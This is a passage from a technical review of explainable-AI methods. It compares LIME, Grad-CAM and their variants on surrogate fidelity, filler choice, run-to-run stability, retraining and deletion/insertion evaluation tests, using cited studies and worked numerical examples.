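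Some recent evidence suggests that richer surrogates fit better. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) used surrogates to imitate DeBERTa, a language model, in grading essays. Random forests reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in its grades on new essays, more than small linear models did. These surrogates imitated the grading model as a whole, so the result doesn't directly test LIME. A random forest is also too large to read, so users get a list of importance scores for its features, which again leaves out the interactions between them.

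One can instead keep the surrogate simple and fit it to the original model over a smaller region. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, which is the size of the region it describes. A smaller region is easier to fit well, but the explanation then applies to fewer inputs.

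### Copies far from the original

LIME's copies of an image cover a large region. The released code removes each superpixel with probability one half, so for a photo with 50 superpixels, only about one copy in 80,000 keeps 40 or more. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that the distance between the copies and the original on ImageNet was typically about 0.7 times the norm of the original. Blacking out half of an evenly bright photo would move it about as far, since $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

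LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies close to the original, but this can't help if LIME never drew any. Tan and colleagues used LIME to explain a ResNet's predictions for 100 photos, with 2,048 copies of each. At kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5, the simple model's R-squared was close to zero.

Suppose a photo has 20 superpixels and the kernel width is 0.25. In their setup, a copy that lacks one superpixel has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a copy that lacks ten has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. LIME's ridge regression balances the weighted errors against a penalty on large coefficients. With weights this small, the errors hardly count, and the best solution is a linear model with coefficients near zero that predicts almost the same number for every copy. (In the film review example, R-squared approached 1 as the kernel narrowed, but that fit had no penalty.)

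This is less damaging to LIME than it sounds, because Tan and colleagues used the Euclidean distance described in the 2016 paper, whereas the released code uses cosine distance. With cosine distance, a copy with half its superpixels gets a weight of 0.50 at the same width of 0.25. The closest match in their experiments is a width of 5, at which most copies of a photo with 40 superpixels get a weight of about 0.45 and the penalty no longer dominates.

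A kernel width is hard to interpret without knowing the distance measure used with it. A toolbox from DEEL, a research project on explainable AI, sets the width to 45 by default, but its documentation warns that the width has to change with the size of the inputs, or all the weights will be close to zero.

Tan and colleagues add random noise to the image instead of removing superpixels, so that the copies stay closer to the original image. Their R-squared was generally higher than LIME's. Because nothing is removed, the explanation also no longer depends on a reference value. However, each method's R-squared was measured on its own copies, and a linear model can more easily imitate the original model's response to small changes. Like a gradient, the explanation describes the effect of small changes to the photo, not the effect of removing whole regions.

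Sampling closer to an input can still help someone who wants to know what matters near it. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) made artificial tables with eight columns. A decision tree used the first three columns to divide the data into six groups, and within each group another rule based on three of the eight columns determined the label. They trained a random forest on this data and ran LIME 100 times on one example from each group.

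LIME mostly picked the columns that divided the data into groups, even where other columns determined the label. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth for one data point, LIME found the three relevant columns, but they tried this in only one of the six groups. They also knew the rule behind the data but not what the forest had learned, so some of the mismatch could come from the forest rather than from LIME.

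### Inputs that never occur

Besides being far from the original, a half-masked photo contains filler that a convolutional network processes like any other part of the scene. The network's training photos contained few scattered, sharp-edged black squares, except perhaps in pictures of objects that look like that.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photos and recorded a ResNet's predictions. With random patches missing, the network classified a photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. When they removed half of each photo, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the photo was missing, most predictions bore little relation to the prediction for the full photo.

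This affects LIME because LIME explains probabilities. If black patches raise the crossword score, the probability of "wolf" falls even if the wolf score stays the same. The linear model then learns how the network responds to black patches, which may have nothing to do with why the network labelled the intact photo "wolf".

The choice of filler therefore changes LIME's explanation. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight filler colours, and the patches ranked most important overlapped across colours hardly more than randomly chosen patches would. Tan and colleagues compared six fillers: black, white, red, blue, yellow and each superpixel's average colour. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the average Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between the top superpixels, stayed below 0.7. For the single top superpixel, two fillers therefore gave different results in over 30%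 of comparisons. Some of this difference may be random, since LIME's explanations also varied between runs with the same filler.

LIME can also produce unrealistic copies of tabular data. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained random forests on census data and explained 250 predictions. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's copies as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records it hadn't seen. When Burger replaced the copies with real records similar to the one being explained, the detector flagged 4.2% of these. The linear model's mean squared error on other similar people fell from 0.017 to 0.006, and the most important feature changed in 90% of cases.

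The effect is large, but the test favours real records because Burger also measured the error on them. Burger switched off LIME's default division of columns into ranges, so the 35.9% may not apply to LIME as most people use it.

For images, vision transformers can avoid this problem because the tokens for a removed patch can be left out, so no filler colour is needed. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer's prediction usually stayed the same even when large parts of the photo were missing. But leaving out tokens requires access to the inside of the model, and LIME was designed to work without that access. Training convolutional networks on masked photos also reduced the problem, but the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original, as with CAM.

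A third option is inpainting, which uses a generative model to fill gaps with realistic content. An earlier inpainting method, LIME-G, produced explanations only about as good as LIME's. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) introduces LILI, which uses a better inpainting model. It also widens the removed areas by a few pixels, because the model could otherwise rebuild a removed object from its leftover edges, as happened with three rose hips.

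The first test compared how realistic the copies were, using a distance between the features that a network detects in altered and real photos. The second test scored the explanations on 100 photos, giving higher scores to those whose most important regions fit into a small crop that the network still recognises.

| Method | Filler | Distance from real photos (lower is better) | Mean explanation score (lower is better) |
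|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Average colour | 30.5 | −1.63 |
| LIME-G | Older inpainting model | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 |
| LILI | Newer inpainting model | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 |

The ranges cover four settings for widening the gaps. LILI's copies were far more realistic, but at its best setting the gain in explanation score equaled that from a crop about 17% smaller at the same class probability. LIME-G's copies were less realistic than LIME's flat patches, yet its explanations scored at least as well, so realism and this score aren't closely related. LILI also took nearly three times as long as LIME, and its rankings varied slightly more between runs.

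LILI made LIME rank the band-aid first in a photo that the network had labelled "band-aid". Lindl and colleagues also tried eight simpler fillers on the photo, including black and several kinds of average colour, but none produced that ranking.

The wolf photo would probably be harder. If LILI removes a patch of snow surrounded by snow, a good inpainting model will fill the gap with more snow. The network's output would barely change, so the snow would get a low coefficient even if the network relied on it.

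### What a high R-squared leaves open

Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They proposed estimating how faithful each explanation is from the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In practice, this estimate is usually R-squared, weighted by the kernel:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - \bar{f}\,\big)^2}$$

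Here $\bar{f}$ is the weighted average of the original model's outputs. A score of 0 means the linear model does no better than always predicting this average. LIME computes the score on the same copies it used to fit the linear model.

lime, the version for the programming language R, prints this value with every explanation. In its documentation's example, the linear model predicts probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99 for flowers to which the original assigns a probability of 1. R-squared is only about 0.67 to 0.70, so a close match on the input itself says little about the fit around it.

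A low R-squared is a useful warning, and would have alerted users to the nearly constant linear models in Tan and colleagues' experiments. A high value is harder to interpret, because R-squared measures only how closely the linear model's outputs match the original's on the altered copies. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) goes further and takes a high value to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behavior well.

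Suppose the probability of "wolf" is 0.9 for an intact photo with 50 superpixels, and each blacked-out superpixel lowers it by 0.015, wherever it is. A linear model fits the masked copies perfectly, with an R-squared of 1, and gives every superpixel a coefficient of 0.015, including a corner of sky that the network may not have used in the intact photo. The coefficients therefore don't show why the network recognised a wolf.

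Telnoff and colleagues' results include an example of the mismatch. Of the segmentations in the table, text boxes plus the background had the highest R-squared but the worst deletion score and second-worst insertion score. Masking the background turns most of the page black, which probably changes the output so much that a linear model can easily predict the effect.

The average error can also hide larger errors close to the input. In an experiment with artificial data, Burger chose 50 points where a network's scores for two classes were about equal and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 near the chosen points, where only 4.3% of the samples lay. The experiment weighted all samples equally, so LIME's kernel, which gives nearby samples more weight, might reduce this difference.

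Two surrogates that fit equally well can differ on which feature matters most. In the census experiment, Burger fitted LIME to similar real records, then refitted it after shuffling the values within columns to break up the original combinations. This changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only drew new records. The error on similar people stayed practically the same, so it gave no basis for choosing between the explanations.

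A surrogate may miss what makes the original model more accurate than simpler ones. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Surrogates that matched the networks' outputs with a high R-squared could still lose the networks' accuracy advantage over simpler models. Some predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on it.

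Choosing LIME's settings to maximise R-squared doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *s-LIME* (2022) tested this on models whose features the researchers knew. For a logistic regression trained on Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, LIME found only 52% of the features that the model used, even at the kernel width with the best R-squared. A variant that samples differently found all of them. On a diabetes dataset, LIME found 88% of the features used by a logistic regression and the variant found 100%, but the difference was smaller for a decision tree, at 94% and 95%.

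Burger recommends measuring the linear model's error on inputs that weren't used to fit it, both close to the original and further away, and checking separately whether the copies are realistic. The second check matters because the linear model would also predict new masked copies perfectly, so testing it on them wouldn't reveal the black-patch problem.

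## Stability under repeated runs, small input changes and retraining

An explanation can change even when nothing that should matter has changed. Two runs of LIME on the same photo can highlight different superpixels. Replacing two words in a text with near-synonyms can push a third word far down LIME's ranking of important words. Two networks with the same design and similar predictions can have different heatmaps because their training started from different random numbers.

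For repeated runs, the usual measure is the Jaccard index. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of most important features in two runs, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of five features share four, their index is 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores the order within each list. It also has to be compared with chance, because two random sets of 20 superpixels from a photo with 40 share ten on average, which gives an index of 0.33.

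Researchers measure stability under small input changes with the local Lipschitz estimate from the first section, which is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, among inputs close to the original. To measure stability under retraining, they train the same architecture several times with different random seeds, explain the same photo with each network, and average the agreement between the heatmaps. They measure agreement as a correlation or as the overlap between the most strongly coloured areas, again using the Jaccard index but with pixels as the features.

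### Repeated runs

Grad-CAM uses no random numbers, so it gives the same heatmap every time for a fixed network and photo, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so each run fits the linear model to different data and can give a different explanation. Fixing the random seed makes LIME's results repeat exactly, but the explanation still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed.

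Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured this variation on a well-known breast cancer dataset. (Their method is not the *s-LIME* of 2022, despite the name.) They trained a random forest to tell benign from malignant tumours using 30 measurements, then ran LIME 100 times on one test case, asking for five features each time. LIME selected only three features consistently. They also computed the average Jaccard index over 20 runs, for that case and for 50 others:

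| Features compared | One test case | Average of 50 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

For the single case, 39% of pairs of runs disagreed about the most important feature, but the same two features always held the top two places. This case was also less stable than most. The researchers used 1,000 copies per run, while the released code makes 5,000 by default for tables. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so it should be less than half as large with 5,000.

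Other models scored much lower. For a recurrent network that predicted sepsis from 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 time points), the top-five index averaged 0.34.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, define two indices of stability across repeated runs, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index measures whether the runs select the same features. It divides the number of features two runs share by the number of features in the explanation, then averages over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature gets the same coefficient each time. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap.

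They tried the indices on a model that predicts whether loan applicants in Italy will repay, using ten runs of LIME with seven features per explanation. Both indices were high with one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, but with a poor choice the same applicant got a different explanation each time. Computing the indices took about ten seconds on a laptop, so any LIME user could run this check.

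The index for coefficients is lenient, though, because it counts runs as agreeing when their intervals overlap. If one run gives a feature a coefficient of 0.1 and another gives it −0.1, both with a margin of 0.15, the runs count as agreeing even though the feature raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. Noisier runs have wider intervals, which overlap more easily.

### Why LIME's runs differ

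Part of the variation comes from features that are nearly tied in importance. Zhou, Hooker and Wang illustrate this with an exactly linear model whose three independent features have weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 random samples, Lasso selected the third feature before the second in about 20% of runs because the two were hard to tell apart.

Tan and colleagues found a more serious problem with images, where two seeds gave explanations with a Jaccard index below 0.4, even with 16,384 copies per run. The kernel width was 0.25, which made the copies' weights so small in their setup that LIME's penalty on large coefficients pushed all the coefficients towards zero.

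LIME displays the superpixels with the largest coefficients even when all the coefficients are near zero. In this setting, each additional missing superpixel divides a copy's weight by about nine million, so the copies closest to the original outweigh all the others combined. Among 16,384 random copies of a photo with 20 superpixels, only about three are missing just one or two superpixels. Those few copies largely determine the ranking, and they change with the random seed.

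Tan and colleagues tested the effects of LIME's weights and penalty separately. Removing the weights made LIME clearly more stable at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. Removing only the penalty helped a little.

All of this depends on the Euclidean distance that Tan and colleagues chose. With the released code's cosine distance, the weights for 20 superpixels and a width of 0.25 are completely different:

| Superpixels missing | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance, same formula | Cosine distance, released code |
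|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-7}$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | $10^{-35}$ | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 10 | $10^{-70}$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 15 | $10^{-104}$ | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The last two columns differ because the released code also takes a square root. With the code's default settings, a thousand copies have a combined weight of roughly 500, while the penalty has a strength of 1, so the penalty has little effect.

An index below 0.4 therefore doesn't describe LIME as most people run it. The experiments at a width of 5, where the weights are closest to the default ones, are probably a better guide. There, LIME gave nearly the same explanations as a variant with a different sampling scheme. That variant's top-20 index was 0.66 with 1,024 copies, or about 16 shared superpixels out of 20. LIME with default settings probably varies noticeably between runs, but much less than the headline example suggests.

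### Repairs and their costs

Making more copies reduces the random error, but halving it takes four times as many copies and so four times the computing time. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained why a network had labelled a photo "Bernese mountain dog". On their computer, a 20-second limit would have allowed about 100 copies, and three runs of that size highlighted visibly different parts of the photo.

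*S-LIME* decides how many copies to make by testing each choice of feature. Lasso adds features one at a time, each time taking the one that correlates most strongly with whatever the linear model has not yet explained. Let $\hat{c}_1$ and $\hat{c}_2$ be the correlations of the two best candidates, $n$ the number of copies, and $s^2$ the variance of the difference for a single copy. *S-LIME* accepts the leading candidate only if

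$$\hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2 > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The factor of 2 is there because a repeated run would have its own random error. If the lead is too small, the method works out how many copies would settle the matter, and starts again. A lead worth only 0.5 on the same scale would need $(1.645/0.5)^2$, or about eleven times as many copies.

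On the single breast cancer case, the top-five index rose from 0.59 to 0.85, and the index for shorter lists rose to 1. On the sepsis data, it rose from 0.34 to 0.99. But *S-LIME* could use up to 10,000 copies in the first experiment and 100,000 in the second, compared with LIME's 1,000, so much of the improvement may come from the extra copies. Its real advantage is a rule for when to stop adding copies. The rule fails if two features matter equally, because no number of copies can separate them, so the user has to set an upper limit. Reporting a tie would be more accurate in that case.

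Zhao and colleagues instead combine the copies with prior knowledge, using Bayesian regression. For one feature, and copies that all have the same weight $w$, the coefficient is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\beta_{\text{copies}}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the value expected beforehand, $\lambda$ is the confidence in it, $\beta_{\text{copies}}$ is the estimate from the copies alone, and $\alpha$ increases as the outputs scatter less around the linear model. The prior doesn't depend on the random copies, so it makes the result more stable.

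LIME's usual ridge regression is the special case $\mu_0 = 0$. This also explains the failure in Tan and colleagues' setting, where $w$ is close to zero and the formula therefore returns the prior, which is zero. A more informative prior would replace that zero, but the copies would still contribute almost nothing.

However, the prior can be wrong. Suppose the copies give a coefficient of 0.1 on average, varying by about 0.05 between runs, while the prior is 0.5 and has nine times the weight of the copies. The combined estimate is 0.46 and varies by only 0.005, so it is ten times more stable but far from what the model does. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking priors from explanations of similar inputs, from tests of the model, or from other explanation methods. If the prior came from Grad-CAM, LIME would need access to the network's internals and could inherit Grad-CAM's errors.

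Tan and colleagues build the weights into the sampling. Instead of drawing copies from everywhere and ignoring most of them, their method draws mainly copies that are close to the original, keeping each superpixel with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

With enough copies, this method approaches LIME's explanation. At a width of 0.5, it removes each superpixel about 2% of the time, and its top-20 index was 0.77 with 1,024 copies.

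At a width of 0.25, the index was 0.998, which is harder to interpret. According to the formula, the method then removes each superpixel with a probability of about one in nine million. For a photo with 40 superpixels, all 1,024 copies would almost always be identical to the original, which leaves no differences to rank the superpixels by. Either the experiment differed from the formula, or the runs agreed because there was almost nothing to measure. The other variant, which adds random noise to the photo, had an index of 0.91.

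One can also choose the copies deliberately. Green LIME, which picks informative copies for tabular data, should need fewer of them for the same precision. But copies chosen to suit a linear model may not show clearly where the original model isn't linear. Another variant, DLIME, replaces the random copies with real records from the training data, which makes it deterministic. But it needs access to that data, and Visani and colleagues warn that it may approximate the model badly in regions with few records.

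### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate in 2018 and found that popular explanation methods, including LIME, did poorly on it. A year later, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that a deliberate change to a photo, too small to see, can greatly alter the explanation without changing the label. They attacked methods such as Integrated Gradients, not Grad-CAM or LIME.

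Whether Grad-CAM reacts strongly to small changes depends on the part of the network after the feature maps. With CAM's two-step head, every photo has the same weights, so the heatmap can't change faster than the feature maps do. With other heads, the gradients can jump. Take the earlier example in which either the muzzle or the ears are enough for "wolf", with a score of $\min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, and let both cells have the same value, close to 0.5:

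| Value of each cell | Wolf score | Grad-CAM, each cell | LIME with equal weights, each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The score and LIME's coefficients barely change, but the Grad-CAM heatmap goes blank. With the two cells as the input, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input is 24.5 for Grad-CAM and 0.5 for LIME. Moving the two values closer to 0.5 can make Grad-CAM's ratio arbitrarily large. This apparent instability accurately reflects a kink in the model, where the gradient drops from 1 to 0.

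This comparison assumes that LIME uses every possible copy. When it uses a random sample instead, the sampling also affects the measurement. Suppose a coefficient varies by 0.01 between runs on the same photo. If we change the photo by 0.0001 and run LIME again, the ratio of the change in the coefficient to the change in the photo will be around 100, even though the sampling caused the difference. Anyone testing LIME on slightly different inputs therefore first has to measure how much its results vary on the same input.

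Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME's stability on text. They explained the predictions of three language models using between 1,000 and 7,000 altered copies of each text, and compared the results with explanations from LIME's default of 5,000. With the original text unchanged, the explanations were on average 82% and 84% similar for two collections of texts, and 71.5% similar for film reviews, which are longer. They criticise an earlier test for using only 500 copies, because that makes LIME look more sensitive to changes in the text than it is.

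They then wrote a program, XAIFooler, that searches for small edits with a large effect on the explanation. It replaces one word at a time and must preserve both the meaning of the text and the predicted label. It also cannot replace the words LIME ranks as most important, since that would itself change the explanation. In one example, a patient describes several symptoms and the model predicts peptic ulcers. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh.

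XAIFooler changed explanations much more than simpler methods of choosing the edits did. This is good evidence that somebody could deliberately manipulate a LIME explanation. It is weaker evidence about ordinary rewording, because XAIFooler searches for the worst case. The edits also had to preserve the predicted label but not its probability, so part of the change in the explanations may reflect a real difference in the model's output.

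An explanation can also stay the same when the prediction changes. In the airliner experiment, the "boxer" heatmap kept highlighting the dog although the prediction had changed completely, which counts as excellent stability under the Lipschitz estimate.

### Retrained models

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* compares Grad-CAM and LIME on retrained networks. The researchers trained networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic 1,367 AI-generated images looked. They trained ten versions of each of six architectures, varying the seed and the split between training and test images. The table gives the average agreement between versions of the same architecture. "Overlap" refers to the top 5% of each heatmap.

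| Architecture | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM overlap | LIME correlation | LIME overlap | LIME R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

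Grad-CAM looks almost perfectly stable for four of the six architectures, but the experiment was an easy test. The researchers retrained only the head of each network, so all ten versions started with the same feature maps. Grad-CAM computes a weighted sum of these maps, and only the weights could differ. The researchers also removed some less useful feature maps from each version before computing the heatmaps, which may have added some variation. Training whole networks from scratch would be a harder test, and the paper cites earlier work in which networks with identical architectures produced different explanations.

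LIME's lower overlap is also hard to compare with Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM heatmaps are smooth enlargements of a small grid, so their strongest areas tend to be large blobs that overlap easily. LIME used up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 random copies, each keeping about 70% of the superpixels. The study doesn't report how much LIME varies between runs on the same network, so some of the disagreement between versions could be sampling noise.

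Agreement between different architectures was much weaker. Correlations between heatmaps were low to moderate on average for Grad-CAM and mostly low for LIME, even for networks that predicted the ratings about equally well.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that it makes no sense to call a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared heatmaps from two stages of the same training run, before and after fine-tuning the deeper layers. To rule out changes caused by corrected mistakes, they kept only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They used two relatives of Grad-CAM, and measured both the overlap of the highlighted areas and the correlation between heatmaps:

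| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting overstate this as a complete reversal, since ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. When stability is measured by correlation, their results put ResNet50V2 first with both methods. This supports a broader version of their argument, that the ranking depends on the measure as well as on the method.

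One reason could be that overlap falls when a heatmap shrinks, even if its location stays the same. If a heatmap shrinks to a quarter of its area without moving, the overlap is only 0.25. ResNet50V2's heatmaps did become much more concentrated with Grad-CAM++.

Elangovan and Ting recommend favouring architectures like DenseNet201 in medicine, because its overlap was nearly the same with both methods they tested. This seems premature, because they trained each network only once and so can't separate the effect of the architecture from random variation between training runs. They also tested neither plain Grad-CAM nor LIME.

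### A faulty method or a changed model

If LIME gives two different explanations for the same prediction of the same model, the difference must come from LIME. After retraining, the difference could also come from changes in the model.

Suppose every wolf in the training photos has both a visible muzzle and visible ears. One training run could produce a network that looks only at the muzzle, and another a network that looks only at the ears. Both would give every such photo the same label, but a faithful explanation would highlight the muzzle for the first network and the ears for the second. A method that gave both networks the same heatmap would be wrong about at least one of them. Zhou, Hooker and Wang likewise point out that models with different starting weights can rely on different correlations in the data, and that different explanations in that case aren't a flaw in the method.

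Elangovan and Ting see changed explanations as a problem even when the explanations are accurate. They think clinicians will have good reason to trust a network less if it highlights one part of the lung before fine-tuning and another part afterwards, while giving the same correct diagnosis.

The two positions differ mostly on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know why this network made a prediction should want the explanation to change when the network does. Whichever position is right, there is a problem for anyone hoping to learn which signs of pneumonia matter, because a sign that one network uses and an equally accurate one ignores can't be essential to the diagnosis. *Non-identifiability* reaches a similar conclusion about psychology. Heatmaps from good models of human ratings highlight different regions, so a heatmap from any one model is weak evidence of what people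 look at.

At least part of the variation in the X-ray results comes from how each method turns gradients into a heatmap. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ were applied to the same networks at the same two stages, so the change in the network was identical for both. Yet for COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++.

### Stable but wrong

In the experiment with a network that couldn't use the bottom of the photo, Grad-CAM coloured that area anyway. It would repeat this error on every run, because the error comes from averaging gradients, which involves no randomness. More computing time can reduce LIME's random variation, but Grad-CAM has no such variation to average out.

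LIME can also be consistently wrong. For ResNet152, the correlation between LIME's explanations of the ten retrained versions was 0.86, but its linear models reproduced only 44% of the variation in the networks' outputs. Visani and colleagues caution that LIME can pass their stability checks and still describe the original model poorly.

A stable and faithful explanation can still mislead people about what a network has learned. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, the two VGG networks had some of the most stable Grad-CAM heatmaps. But their predictions of authenticity followed people's ratings of image quality, and once the researchers accounted for quality, the predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03). Anyone who took those heatmaps to show what makes an image look authentic would have drawn the same wrong conclusion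 from all ten versions.

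## How explanations are tested

Researchers usually don't know which parts of a photo a network used, so they test explanations indirectly. They remove the highlighted regions and see how the output changes, try the explanation method on a model built to rely on known features, compare the heatmap with an outline drawn by a person, or check whether the explanation helps someone with a task.

### Deletion and insertion curves

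*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two best-known removal tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the most important pixels first. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under a curve of the class probability after each step. A good heatmap gives a small area for deletion and a large area for insertion.

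Suppose a photo has four regions of equal size and the probability of "wolf" is 0.9. The network relies mostly on the snow. Removing the snow lowers the probability by 0.5, removing the muzzle lowers it by 0.2, and removing the ears lowers it by 0.1, whichever other regions are missing. Removing the trees changes nothing. One heatmap ranks the snow first and another ranks the animal first:

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
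|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, muzzle, ears, trees | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Muzzle, ears, snow, trees | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.475 |

The area comes from joining the points with straight lines. With $n$ steps and probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_n$, it is

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{i-1}+p_i}{2}$$

The snow heatmap gets the better score, although most people would find the other one more plausible. With the same filler, the insertion area is 0.70 for the snow heatmap and 0.525 for the other, so the snow heatmap scores better on both tests.

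They can differ when regions work together. Suppose the wolf photo also contains some irrelevant trees. In one version, either the muzzle or the ears are enough for "wolf", and in the other, the network needs both. A good heatmap ranks the muzzle first, the ears second and the trees last, while a bad one ranks the trees ahead of the ears.

| | Deletion, good heatmap | Deletion, bad heatmap | Insertion, good heatmap | Insertion, bad heatmap |
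|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both regions are needed | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

If either the muzzle or the ears are enough for the prediction, restoring the muzzle alone brings back the full score, so insertion can't detect that the ears are in the wrong place. Deletion can't detect this error if the network needs both regions, because removing the muzzle alone destroys the score.

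Two simpler measures have the same blind spots. Sarpong and Commey describe comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when the top few features are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those features are kept. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a paper from November 2026, studies cases in which such criteria rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Sarpong and Commey also list completeness as a measure, but methods like Integrated Gradients are complete by design, so completeness can't show whether one of their explanations is better than another.

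Petsiuk and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and LIME on ImageNet photos, along with a sliding grey patch and their own method, RISE:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet (lower is better) | Insertion, ResNet (higher is better) | Deletion, VGG | Insertion, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
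| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

LIME does slightly better than Grad-CAM in every comparison, but some of the gaps are tiny. RISE does best. It dims random parts of the photo and measures the model's output, much as the tests do, so some of its lead probably comes from that similarity.

### Unrealistic inputs and the choice of filler

The main objection to removal tests also applies to LIME's masked copies. The probability of "wolf" may fall because removing part of the image makes it unrealistic, not because the removed part was evidence for "wolf".

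In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photos was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

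If an oval patch of a photo appears on a plain canvas, a network may classify it as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore used a blurred canvas, which has no sharp edges, for the insertion test. They used a constant colour for the deletion test, because a good network can often guess blurred details from the surroundings.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends the deletion test over the insertion test because deletion begins with a real photo. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that about 80% of the deletion score came from steps at which the images were still fairly realistic to the network, whereas 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which they were not.

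Picard and colleagues found that deletion scores depend heavily on the filler used to replace the removed pixels. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photos, and the ranking of the methods changed depending on whether the filler was noise, a constant colour or shuffled parts of the photo. The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 fillers. They don't treat this stability as an advantage, because insertion may simply give the best scores to methods that make the image look realistic again in the fewest steps.

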